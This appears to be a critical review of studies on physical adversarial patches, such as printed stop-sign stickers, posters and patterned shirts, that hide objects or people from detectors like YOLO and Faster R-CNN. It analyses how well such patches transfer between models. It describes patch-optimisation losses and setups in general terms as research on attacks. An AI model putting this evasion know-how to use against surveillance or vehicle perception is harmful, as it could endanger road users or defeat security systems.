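Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was not yet any evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. Such evidence appeared within a few months. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Attack on Faster R-CNN Object Detector*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) designed physical patterns directly against Faster R-CNN, and the stop-sign patterns that Eykholt and colleagues computed on YOLOv2 appeared the same year. In Robohub's *physical adversarial examples against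 deep neural networks*, the makers of the original signs call detectors "the next logical step" after their attack on classifiers.

The new patterns worked despite shifting boxes, changing scale and visible surroundings, so none of these makes a physical attack on a detector impossible. But the patterns were computed on detectors, so they are not evidence that the 2017 signs, made for LISA-CNN, would have worked on YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The finding of Lu and colleagues about those signs still stands.

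The stickered signs may still have posed a risk. Lu and colleagues dismissed attacks on road-sign classifiers on the grounds that no application needs to classify close-cropped signs, except as a component of a detector. That exception could matter a good deal, because an engineer might use one network to find signs and a second, smaller one to read them. A detector that reliably found the stickered sign would then pass it to the network that the stickers were made to fool. Whether the stickers worked would depend on how accurately the detector had cropped the sign, and nobody measured that effect in the 2017 exchange.

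## From YOLO to Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs

The signs that failed to fool detectors in 2017 carried patterns computed on a classifier. Eykholt and colleagues, several of whom had worked on those signs, then computed patterns on YOLOv2 and tested whether the same prints also hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN. Other groups computed patterns on Faster R-CNN and tested them on YOLO and several other detectors.

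### A poster and two stickers

Eykholt and colleagues made two hiding patterns. One is an octagonal poster that covers the whole face of an American stop sign. The other is a pair of rectangular stickers for the top and bottom of the sign. To place the stickers accurately, the group printed the whole sign, cut out the two stickers and used the rest of the print as a stencil. As in 2017, only the stickers are patches in the strict sense.

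The group's earlier method penalised the overall strength of the pattern, which produced pixelated prints that worked less well at a distance. For the detector, the group instead penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and the smoother prints worked from further away.

They filmed each pattern indoors and outdoors, from 30 feet inwards. The table gives the frames in which each detector reported no stop sign:

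| Pattern and place | Missed by YOLOv2 (surrogate) | Missed by Faster R-CNN (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Indoors, the poster fooled Faster R-CNN as often as it fooled YOLOv2, the detector it was made for. Outdoors, the poster's transfer rate was little more than half its white-box rate, and the stickers' transfer rate was less than a third of their white-box rate. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a real vehicle would act on the majority of frames rather than on a few. By that rule, both the poster and the stickers would have hidden the sign from YOLOv2 indoors and outdoors, but from Faster R-CNN only indoors.

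### What the frame counts can support

The mismatched thresholds, 0.1 for YOLOv2 and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN, make transfer look better than it was. The near-identical indoor figures for the poster are therefore weak evidence that the attack transferred in full. The outdoor gap is more convincing because it appeared despite the thresholds. Lowering Faster R-CNN's threshold could only reduce the transfer rates of 40.2% and 18.9%, and raising YOLOv2's to its usual 0.25 could only increase the white-box rates.

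The frame totals also differ between the detectors, although Eykholt and colleagues write that they used the same videos for both. Faster R-CNN has 16 fewer frames for the indoor poster and 19 more for the outdoor stickers. They do not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter for the outdoor results. If Faster R-CNN found the sign in all 19 extra frames of the sticker video, its miss rate on the other 230 would still be only 20.4%. If six frames are missing from its count for the outdoor poster, and it missed the sign in all six, its miss rate for that video would rise to 41.9%.

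The lack of a bare sign for comparison is a bigger problem, though in some conditions a detector misses hardly any bare signs. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) put an ordinary stop sign next to each of their printed ones and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away. Faster R-CNN, at a threshold of 0.3, found the ordinary sign in all 1,217 frames of three videos. It could have missed some at a threshold of 0.8, and nobody knows how it would have handled a bare sign in the laboratory where Eykholt and colleagues filmed. In their outdoor sticker video, the stickers can account for at most the 47 misses in 249 frames, however the detector would have handled a bare sign.

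The drop from indoors to outdoors is the most reliable comparison, because it compares each detector with itself at a fixed threshold. On YOLOv2, the poster kept 85% of its indoor rate and the stickers kept 75%. On Faster R-CNN, they kept 47% and 32%. Four short videos are limited evidence, but both patterns lost much more on the victim, Faster R-CNN, than on the surrogate, YOLOv2.

The cause is less certain. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that poor light, distance and sharp angles left only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering visible. If the pattern affected Faster R-CNN only weakly to begin with, losing its details would reduce its effect more there than on YOLO. Alternatively, Faster R-CNN may detect stop signs less reliably in a laboratory because it is an unusual place for them.

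### Patterns computed on Faster R-CNN

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported the first counts for transfer in the opposite direction. Two months after testing the classifier-made signs, they computed patterns on Faster R-CNN and tried them on YOLO 9000, which comes from the same paper as YOLOv2.

They recorded 22 videos of a camera approaching stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame so that they could map the same pattern onto each sign. They then optimised the pattern to lower the average, across the training frames, of the highest stop-sign score in each frame. This produced three patterns, each covering the whole sign. They stopped optimising the first two once these fooled the detector in 90% of a separate set of frames. They optimised the third for a large, fixed number of steps,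 and it ended up far more extreme.

The patterns, pasted digitally into 260 frames, hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 248 (95%) and from YOLO in 75 (29%). Faster R-CNN had found the unaltered sign in every frame. Nothing was printed for this test, so the drop comes from the change of detector. YOLO missed the altered signs much more often in front of trees (57 of 104) than against the sky (18 of 156). Lu and colleagues write that the digital patterns fool YOLO about half of the time, which fits the tree frames but not the total.

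For the physical test, the researchers stuck the prints onto a real 30-inch sign and drove past. They also counted detections of an ordinary 20-inch sign, but only for Faster R-CNN. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in 152 of 356 frames, a lower share than for the altered signs (187 of 358). The ordinary sign's smaller size may partly explain this. Either way, the sky videos are not evidence that the patterns hid anything from Faster R-CNN, since it missed the unaltered sign in more than half the frames.

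The tree videos are more useful, since Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in 185 of 195 frames. Added up over darker and brighter prints and over three distances, the results in front of trees were:

| Printed pattern | Missed by Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | Missed by YOLO (victim) | Ordinary sign missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23 of 81 (28%) | 14 of 81 (17%) | 1 of 81 |
| Second | 53 of 79 (67%) | 30 of 79 (38%) | 3 of 37 |
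| Third, most extreme | 64 of 77 (83%) | 56 of 77 (73%) | 6 of 77 |

These totals probably overstate how well the first two patterns transferred. Of YOLO's 44 misses with them, 41 came from the farthest distance, where YOLO might have missed an ordinary sign too. Close up, the second pattern hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 17 of 22 frames but from YOLO in only 2. The third and most extreme pattern hid it from both detectors in 10 of 18 frames and was the only one that clearly worked on YOLO at that range.

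Lu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the digital and printed results to see which conditions predicted success. The choice of detector mattered most, ahead of printing and distance, and they describe the generalisation to YOLO as "not strong". They ran both detectors at default settings. If those were the defaults that Eykholt and colleagues give, 0.8 for Faster R-CNN and 0.25 for YOLOv2, then the surrogate, Faster R-CNN, had the stricter threshold this time, which exaggerated the drop in success on YOLO. The thresholds would then have biased the two studies in opposite directions, but both found that the patterns usually worked less well on the detector they weren't made for.

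These results are not evidence about patches that cover only part of a sign. Lu and colleagues also tried such patches, but even on Faster R-CNN in digital images, the patches only sometimes hid a distant sign and did not hide nearer ones.

### One surrogate and seven other detectors

Chen and colleagues compared a wider range of detectors. They computed their patterns on a Faster R-CNN whose backbone, the convolutional layers that turn an image into a feature map, was Inception-V2. They changed only the red part of the stop sign. One print was meant to make the detector report a person, another a sports ball, and a third anything other than a stop sign.

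They photographed each print indoors from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then ran the photographs through seven other detectors from a public library, all trained on COCO. Any stop-sign box with a confidence of at least 0.3 counted as a failure of the attack, which is a stricter test than the library's default of 0.5. The table gives the number of photographs, out of 15, in which each detector reported no stop sign:

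| Detector and backbone | "Person" print | "Sports ball" print | Untargeted print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-V2 (surrogate) | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-V2 | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| SSD, MobileNet-V2 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| SSD, Inception-V2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

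The surrogate missed the sign in 36 of 45 photographs (80%), and the seven victims missed it in 78 of 315 cases (25%). Results varied widely between victims, though. The "person" print worked on one SSD, a one-stage detector, in 13 of 15 photographs, but it did almost nothing to three versions of Faster R-CNN that differ from the surrogate in their backbone. Sharing the surrogate's backbone was not enough for the attack to transfer reliably either, as the results for the SSD with Inception-V2 show. The most vulnerable victim was another Faster R-CNN with a related backbone. A single test of "YOLO against Faster R-CNN" could therefore give a quite different result with another version of either detector.

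Chen and colleagues did not photograph an ordinary sign from these 15 positions, but the untargeted print can partly serve as a control. Six of the seven victim detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of it, so neither the distances nor the angles prevented detection. Those six detectors' misses with the other two prints must therefore come from the prints. The computed details of the prints need not be the cause, however, because a random pattern that changed the red area as much might also have caused some misses.

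Chen and colleagues suggest that the patterns mostly failed to transfer because they were made with an iterative method, and iterative methods had also hurt transfer between image classifiers. They did not print a pattern made with a non-iterative method for comparison. All three prints were made with the same method, so it cannot explain why the "person" print transferred so much better than the untargeted one.

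### Stickers computed on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN

*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used real patches and tested transfer both ways. Its surrogates were YOLOv3, the successor of YOLOv2, and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, both trained on COCO. The loss for the hiding patches rewarded changes inside the network as well as in its final scores. The researchers printed these patches on an ordinary office printer and stuck them on a stop sign with a pole, covering 20 to 25% of the sign. They also printed creation patches, meant to make detectors report a stop sign, as posters 60 centimetres square.

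They filmed from up to 25 metres away and ran the recordings through other detectors at a threshold of 0.5. SSD found the ordinary sign only up to 15 metres, so they gave it shortened clips that went no further than about 12.5 metres. The percentages are the share of frames in which the attack worked:

| Surrogate and patch | Place | Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3* | SSD | R-FCN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
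| YOLOv3, hiding | Indoors | 21% | 71.6% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| YOLOv3, hiding | Outdoors | 10% | 46% | 19.2% | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN, hiding | Indoors | 98.7% | 90.7% | 91% | 85.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, hiding | Outdoors | 76.8% | 78% | 72% | 58% |
| YOLOv3, creation | Indoors | 51.8% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| YOLOv3, creation | Outdoors | 48.2% | 8.4% | 47.4% | 56.2% |

*Whichever of the two was not the surrogate.

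Hiding patches computed on YOLOv3 had little effect on Faster R-CNN. Their outdoor success rate was 10%, which is of the same order as the 18.9% Eykholt and colleagues reported. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN worked very well on YOLOv3, which is hard to reconcile with the weak transfer Lu and colleagues had found. The two studies used different YOLO versions, methods and prints, so we can't tell from these results what caused the difference.

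To interpret the 98.7% rate, we need to know how often YOLOv3 misses a sign with no patch, which Zhao and colleagues also measured. YOLOv3 found the ordinary sign in every frame up to 20 metres when the camera faced it directly, and in 93% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. Its worst result was 72%, at the longest distance and an angle of 60 degrees. Ordinary misses can therefore explain only a small part of the transfer to YOLOv3, at least in conditions like those of that test. Zhao and colleagues give no such rates for R-FCN or Mask R-CNN. They also did not test a plain sticker of the same size, so the effect of covering up to a quarter of the sign remains unknown.

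In all eight comparisons, the transferred hiding patches did worse outdoors. In the white-box test, patches computed on YOLOv3 hid a sign with a pole from that detector in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors, so they kept 57% of their indoor rate. The same type of patch kept less of its indoor rate when transferred to Faster R-CNN (about 48%), R-FCN (37%) and Mask R-CNN (18%). It kept 64% on SSD, but the SSD clips left out the longer distances. The results for the first three detectors resemble the pattern that Eykholt and colleagues found, although the difference is small for Faster R-CNN and the white-box and transfer rates may come from different recordings.

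Hiding patches do worse outdoors, but the transfer rate of creation patches rose from 2% indoors to 56.2% outdoors on Mask R-CNN and from 20% to 47.4% on R-FCN. This suggests that daylight and weather spoiling the printed pattern is not the only reason hiding patches do worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which would make it easy to add one and hard to hide one. That alone does not explain the difference between indoors and outdoors, but they also found that the surroundings affect detection. Removing the pole outdoors raised the white-box rate on YOLOv3 from 53% to 76.6%. A street scene probably makes a detector more likely to report a stop sign, with or without a pattern on it.

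Some of the outdoor drop in the stop-sign videos of Eykholt and colleagues could have the same cause. The transferred patterns still hid the sign much less often outdoors, but the measurements cannot separate the effect of damage to the pattern from that of the more familiar setting.

### How later papers summarised the tests

Other papers greatly simplified these mixed results when citing them. In their comparison table, Zhao and colleagues describe Chen and colleagues' signs as unable to transfer, although an SSD missed one of them in 13 of 15 photographs. For Eykholt and colleagues, they give only the 18% for stickers outdoors and leave out the much higher rates indoors and with the poster.

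In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) claim more broadly that patterns computed on YOLOv2 transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN and vice versa, but that patterns from either transfer well to single-shot detectors. They did not test this in their own experiments, which hid cars from an overhead camera system running YOLOv3. They cite *NaturalAE*, in which Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) printed altered road signs meant to look weathered rather than tampered with.

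Xue and colleagues computed their signs on YOLOv2 and on Faster R-CNN with Inception-V2, and tested them on SSD with two backbones, Inception-V2 and MobileNet-V2. The highest transfer rates for the three types of sign were 51.11%, 57.78% and 77.78%, compared with best white-box rates of 73.33% indoors and 82.22% outdoors. All five percentages are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the number of photographs in each set was 45 or a multiple of 45.

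The figures from Xue and colleagues concern one specific detector, SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector). Du and colleagues' term "single-shot detector" is easy to misread because it can mean any one-stage detector, including YOLOv2. Under that reading, their claim would contradict itself, because patterns from Faster R-CNN would transfer both poorly and well to YOLOv2.

"Transfer well" is too general even for SSD. Chen and colleagues had used the same kind of surrogate and the same two kinds of SSD, and misses ranged from 0 to 13 out of 15, depending on the print and the backbone. SSD also has trouble detecting distant signs, which can make a hiding pattern look more effective than it is unless the researchers shorten the clips or test an ordinary sign from the same positions.

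The other half of the claim, about YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, fits the results for Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor stickers and for Lu and colleagues' first two patterns at close range. It does not fit the results for the poster indoors, where Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 85.9% of frames at its strict threshold, or for Lu and colleagues' most extreme pattern, which hid the sign from YOLO in 73% of frames when the sign was in front of trees.

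## Person-hiding patches across YOLO and Faster R-CNN

People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary in build, clothing and pose, and have no flat surface that shows where the patch should go. Thys and colleagues nevertheless printed a patch optimised against YOLOv2, about 40 centimetres square, filmed people holding it in front of their bodies, and judged that it worked quite well. People had to hold it in the right position because the optimisation had always placed it at the centre of the person.

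"Fooling automated surveillance cameras" (Thys et al., 2019) gives no success rate for its printed patch, even on YOLOv2, because Thys et al. did not count the frames in which the patch hid the person. Their digital test used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean photographs as ground truth, so its clean recall is 100% by construction. The paper reports that the patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN but gives no number.

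### Four detectors and a retrained copy of each

Wu and colleagues supplied many of the missing numbers. They optimised their patches on 10,000 COCO photographs with people in them, by much the same procedure as Thys and colleagues but with a different loss. Apart from a small smoothness penalty, it was:

$$L(P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \max(s_i + 1,\; 0)^2\right]$$

Here *P* is the patch and *s* is the detector's raw score for candidate box *i*, which is positive when the detector judges that the box contains an object and negative otherwise. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box at −0.5 adds 0.25, and a box at −3 adds nothing. The optimisation therefore focuses on lowering the highest scores.

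The group computed patches on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, R50-C4 and R50-FPN, using downloaded weights trained on COCO. Both Faster R-CNN versions use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as their backbone. R50-C4 makes its proposals from a single feature map. R50-FPN uses a feature pyramid, a set of maps at several resolutions, which helps it find objects of different sizes. The group also trained a second copy of each detector from scratch.

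### Average precision with pasted patches

The table gives each downloaded detector's AP for "person" when the group pasted the patches digitally. A lower number means a stronger attack.

| Patch on each person | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Computed on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
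| Computed on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Computed on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

Covering alone lowers AP substantially. The YOLOv2 patch lowers R50-FPN's AP by 60.7 points, from 82.2 to 21.5, but a plain grey rectangle lowers it by 32.2. Wu and colleagues call all their computed patches highly effective because each lowers AP by at least 29%. In the weakest case, the R50-C4 patch lowers YOLOv3's AP by 24 points, and a grey rectangle lowers it by 16.

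Ordinary pictures lower AP about as much as a grey patch does. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues pasted a cropped photograph of a cat onto people and measured an AP of 50.8 on R50-C4 and 49.9 on R50-FPN. With the classifier-made pattern of Brown and colleagues, AP was 51.9 and 54.0. The pattern lowered AP slightly less than grey did on both detectors, so its computed design did not help to hide people. This is better evidence on transfer from classifiers than the single photograph in *DPatch*, although Brown and colleagues designed their pattern to attract attention, not to erase people.

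### The corrected ratios

With grey as the control, the YOLOv2 patch has a corrected ratio of 1.08 on R50-FPN. For the R50-C4 patch on YOLOv3, the ratio is far lower:

$$\frac{65.6 - 57.6}{65.6 - 17.8} = \frac{8.0}{47.8} \approx 0.17$$

The R50-C4 patch had about a sixth of the effect of YOLOv3's own patch. Without the correction, its ratio would be 0.38 (24.0/63.8), more than double the corrected ratio. Using random noise as the control gives 1.06 for the first pair and 0.24 for the second, so the contrast between the pairs does not depend on using grey as the control.

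The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Patch computed on | Tested on R50-C4 | Tested on R50-FPN | Tested on YOLOv2 | Tested on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| R50-FPN | 1.17 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| YOLOv2 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.99 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |

The ratio of 0.99 from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3 is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' claim that attacks on YOLOv2 transfer poorly to YOLOv3 because YOLOv3 can give one object several labels and detects small objects better. YOLOv3 had both properties in this test too, and the YOLOv2 patch still worked almost as well as YOLOv3's own. These two properties are therefore not enough to stop a YOLOv2 patch from transferring, at least when the patch is pasted in digitally.

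### Why the two directions differ

Wu and colleagues noticed that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective on YOLO. The corrected ratios show the same pattern, averaging 0.94 for the four transfers from YOLO to Faster R-CNN and 0.41 for the four in the other direction.

Part of this gap comes from the ratio's denominator, the AP drop caused by the target detector's own patch, which was very large for the YOLO detectors. YOLOv3's own patch lowered its AP to 47.8 points below the grey level, while R50-FPN's own patch lowered its AP by only 26.5. The R50-FPN patch lowered YOLOv3's AP by 25.4 points, almost as much as it lowered R50-FPN's. Its ratio is only 0.53 because the 25.4 is divided by YOLOv3's 47.8.

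Transfer between YOLOv3 and R50-FPN is nearly symmetrical when measured as a share of each detector's AP under grey. YOLOv3 keeps 61% of that AP against the R50-FPN patch, and R50-FPN keeps 63% against the YOLOv3 patch. Most of the asymmetry in the table comes from the YOLOv2 patch, which was strong on every detector, and the R50-C4 patch, which was weak on both YOLOs. The R50-C4 patch may simply be poorly optimised, since the R50-FPN and YOLOv2 patches both lowered R50-C4's AP more than it did.

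The group also used different image sizes for the two kinds of detector. For YOLO, they resized images to 640 by 640 pixels both when computing the patches and when testing them. For Faster R-CNN, they computed the patches on images with a shorter side of only 250 pixels and tested them on images with a shorter side of 800. A patch 40 pixels wide in one of the small images would be 128 pixels wide in the Faster R-CNN test and about 102 pixels wide in YOLO's version of the image. The optimisation for Faster R-CNN therefore couldn't adjust the detail that appears at these larger sizes, whereas the YOLO patches were computed and tested with people at the same scale.

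The group deliberately chose the lower resolution because they found it produced more effective attacks on Faster R-CNN, but it may have made the patches less effective on YOLO. Computing a Faster R-CNN patch on 640-pixel images and testing it on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 would separate the two explanations.

Image size cannot fully explain the differences in transfer, because the R50-C4 and R50-FPN patches share the same image size. On YOLOv2, the R50-C4 patch left an AP of 37.9, while the R50-FPN patch left 22.6. The feature pyramid is a plausible reason for this gap. To hide a person from R50-FPN, a patch has to suppress proposals from feature maps at several resolutions, so it may depend less on appearing at one particular size.

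The losses also differed. For the YOLO detectors, the formula used the score for the class "person". For Faster R-CNN, it used the first stage's score for objects of any kind, so those patches were not trained directly against the stage that decides whether a proposal is a person. Because the detector, image size and score all changed together, the table is good evidence about these particular patches but much weaker evidence that Faster R-CNN is a bad surrogate in general.

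### The same architecture with new weights

The next table shows the AP under each patch on the detector used to make it and on the retrained copy, with the AP under a plain grey patch in brackets.

| Patch computed on | AP of that detector (grey) | AP of its retrained copy (grey) |
|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 24.5 (45.9) | 24.5 (49.6) |
| R50-FPN | 23.5 (50.0) | 19.6 (50.8) |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7 (48.0) | 7.5 (47.1) |
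| YOLOv3 | 17.8 (65.6) | 36.1 (57.5) |

For the first three, new weights made no difference or helped the attacker. The group also computed patches on the retrained copies of Faster R-CNN, so the corrected ratio can be calculated in both directions for that detector, and it lies between 0.93 and 0.98. These patches clearly exploit something that training on COCO repeatedly produces in the same architecture.

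The YOLOv3 patch, by contrast, lost more than half its effect on the retrained copy of YOLOv3, although Wu and colleagues write that all patches transferred well to the retrained models. Relative to a grey patch, it lowered the original model's AP by 47.8 points and the retrained copy's by only 21.4. The YOLOv2 patch lowered the retrained YOLOv3's AP further, to 25.7. Changing the weights within one architecture thus weakened the YOLOv3 patch more than changing the architecture weakened the YOLOv2 patch.

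The retrained YOLOv3 may not be a faithful copy. Its clean AP was 74.5, compared with 81.6 for the downloaded version, while the other three copies were within a point of their originals. Its training procedure probably differed from the original's in more than the random starting weights.

The group then tried the patches on other image sets and on six more detectors, including Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and versions of Faster R-CNN with larger backbones. AP for "person" fell considerably on all six. FCOS differs most from the surrogates because it has no candidate boxes with preset shapes. It predicts a box directly from each point of the feature map and estimates how close that point is to the object's centre.

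### Printed posters

For the physical test, the group printed ten posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. They took four photographs of each poster at each location, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They also photographed people without a poster, for a total of 630 photographs. With 60 photographs per poster, a success rate near one half has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, or more if photographs from the same location tend to have the same result.

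One poster carried the YOLOv2 patch, and three carried patches that the group had computed on YOLOv2 together with other detectors. Three more carried variants of the YOLOv2 patch that the group had computed differently. The remaining three were controls: a white poster, a crop of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which resembles the YOLOv2 patch, and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down.

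The upside-down poster is the most informative of these controls because it has the same colours, contrasts and size as the working patch and came from the same printer, yet it performed poorly. If any busy, colourful print could hide a person, the poster would have worked upside down too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the computed patches exploit specialised behaviour the detector has learned.

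R50-FPN was the most robust detector, with only a slight drop in performance. In the digital test, by contrast, the YOLOv2 patch had cut its AP from 82.2 to 21.5. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, lists approximate best success rates for the posters of 70% on YOLOv2, 40% on YOLOv3 and 10% on Faster R-CNN. Each figure is the best result for that detector, so the three may come from different posters.

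The fall from 70% to 10% does not measure only the effect of changing the model, because some of the posters had R50-FPN among their surrogates. One of them carried a patch computed on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN together, which had lowered R50-FPN's AP to 23.2 when pasted digitally. This poster also worked poorly against R50-FPN, even though it was not a pure transfer attack. Much of the loss of effectiveness on this detector must therefore come from printing and photographing the patch, or from the photographs being easier than COCO's, where people are often small or partly hidden. No poster carried a patch computed on Faster R-CNN alone, so the experiment has no printed white-box rate to compare with the transfer results.

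The thresholds also differed. The group tuned the threshold for every detector except YOLOv2, for which it used a cutoff of zero. This was presumably on the raw scale, where positive scores mean that a person is present and zero corresponds to a probability of one half. With a lower cutoff, YOLOv2 would have kept more boxes, narrowing the gap between the white-box and transfer rates.

The most vulnerable detector was FCOS, which the group had never used to compute a patch. Wu and colleagues suggest that FCOS is vulnerable because a poster covers the centre of the body, which FCOS relies on to place its boxes. But they also report that the control posters did not fool it, even though a white poster covers the centre just as completely. Covering the centre is therefore not enough by itself, though it may make FCOS more susceptible to a computed pattern.

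Studies disagree on how well digital results predict printed ones. Wu and colleagues found that the two correlated well, although every patch lost some strength in print. After a test with small paper figures, they attributed the loss mainly to the camera. In *AdvSerial*, a study of patterned clothing filmed by elevated cameras, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that digital success rates do not reliably predict physical ones. Both can be true if a patch that is strong digitally tends to be strong in print on the same detector. The prediction can fail badly for a detector other than YOLOv2, as it did for R50-FPN.

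### Shirts

Unlike a flat poster, a shirt folds, stretches and curves around the body. The group printed eight shirts, four of them with versions of the YOLOv2 patch. These four used two patch sizes, with the pattern either printed once or mirrored at its edges to fill the whole shirt. The group photographed a person at ten locations, from the front and back and from two distances, for a total of 360 photographs, including those without a patterned shirt.

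The shirts with YOLOv2 patterns fooled YOLOv2 about half the time, but Wu and colleagues write that they "do not transfer well to other detectors". Niederhut puts the best shirt's success rate at roughly 0% on both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Each shirt appears in only 40 photographs, so a shirt that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of several percent. The posters had fooled FCOS most easily, but it was quite robust against the shirts. Wu and colleagues suspect that the shirts looked more like the clothing in FCOS's training images. Smaller patterns also did worse than larger ones.

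The University of Maryland's project page, *Invisibility cloak* (2019), advertises a pullover whose patterns evade "most common object detectors". Its demonstration uses YOLOv2, the surrogate detector. The claim goes well beyond the success rates that the paper reports for printed garments.

Printed cloth can fool Faster R-CNN if the attacker computes the pattern on Faster R-CNN. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on YOLOv2 and on Faster R-CNN, printed them on white T-shirts and filmed a moving person. With a new wearer in a new place, the shirts succeeded 59% of the time against YOLOv2 and 48% against Faster R-CNN, around 10 points lower than in digital tests. Folds, movement and ordinary printing therefore do not protect Faster R-CNN, so the near-zero rates for the YOLOv2 shirts against it need another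 explanation, such as the change of model. Niederhut reports that Xu and colleagues also found that transferred attacks tended to succeed less than 10% of the time.

Niederhut ran a transfer test of his own with patterns that cover an entire shirt. He computed a small square element on YOLOv2, repeating it across people's clothing at every step of the optimisation, and did the same on YOLOv3. He then filmed one person in each shirt from two metres away for about six seconds, while the wearer turned 20 degrees to either side. At a detection threshold of 0.4, the share of frames without a detected person was:

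| Shirt pattern computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 100% | 0% |

The white-box rates are far higher than those for the earlier shirts, but neither pattern hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in any frame. The detector's average confidence, which counts a missed person as zero, was 0.87 for the YOLOv2 shirt and 0.93 for the YOLOv3 shirt. It had the same R50-C4 design on which Wu and colleagues' pasted YOLOv2 patch had reached a corrected ratio of 1.16.

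The results come from about 200 frames per shirt, taken from one short clip of one person in one place, so they amount to little more than a single trial per shirt. A person two metres from the camera is also easy to detect. The zeros show that transfer can fail completely at close range even when the white-box attack is nearly perfect, but they don't establish a general rate.

Niederhut suspects that earlier papers reported good transfer because they measured AP rather than counting missed people. This fits Wu and colleagues' results for shirts, where the boxes were fragmented. It explains their poster results less well, since R50-FPN was robust to posters by both measures. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) again claims strong transfer in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. Its comparisons use mAP on INRIA and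 COCO images, so the claim could be consistent with near-zero success for a printed shirt.

Patch size is another reason for caution when comparing garments from different studies. Niederhut printed one YOLOv2 patch on two T-shirts, at 35 by 25 centimetres and at 25 by 19, about half the area. In this white-box test, the larger print hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 43% of frames, the smaller one in 22%, and a checkerboard shirt in none.

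## Transfer among newer YOLO versions and transformer detectors

Wu and colleagues and Niederhut made their person-hiding patches using YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, all designed between 2015 and 2018. Newer detectors include many more YOLO versions and detectors built around a transformer, a type of network in which each part of an image can draw information directly from every other part. Researchers have measured transfer between many of these newer detectors, but almost always with patches pasted into digital photographs.

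### Ten patches for each of 28 detectors

Bayer and colleagues made the widest comparison. They computed ten patches on each of 28 detectors with public COCO-trained weights, then tested all 280 patches on every detector. The detectors came from six model groups: YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. RT-DETR is a transformer detector and the only one outside the YOLO family.

Every patch began as random noise and went through 100 rounds of optimisation on INRIA photographs, with random changes in size, colour, perspective and rotation. For YOLOv7, the loss was the highest objectness score of any candidate box. The newer detectors have no separate objectness score, so the group used the highest class score instead. They then pasted the patches onto the people in INRIA test photographs and COCO photographs, and measured how far mAP fell.

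The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models produced the patches that lowered mAP the most across all detectors. These models were also the most resistant to patches from the other groups. Patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models were much less effective than the rest on both image sets.

Patches trained on YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR transferred poorly partly because they had little effect even on those detectors. Patches from almost every other group lowered the mAP of YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did, and the same was true of RT-DETR. The researchers used the same learning rate and number of rounds for every detector, and these settings may have suited the other YOLO models better.

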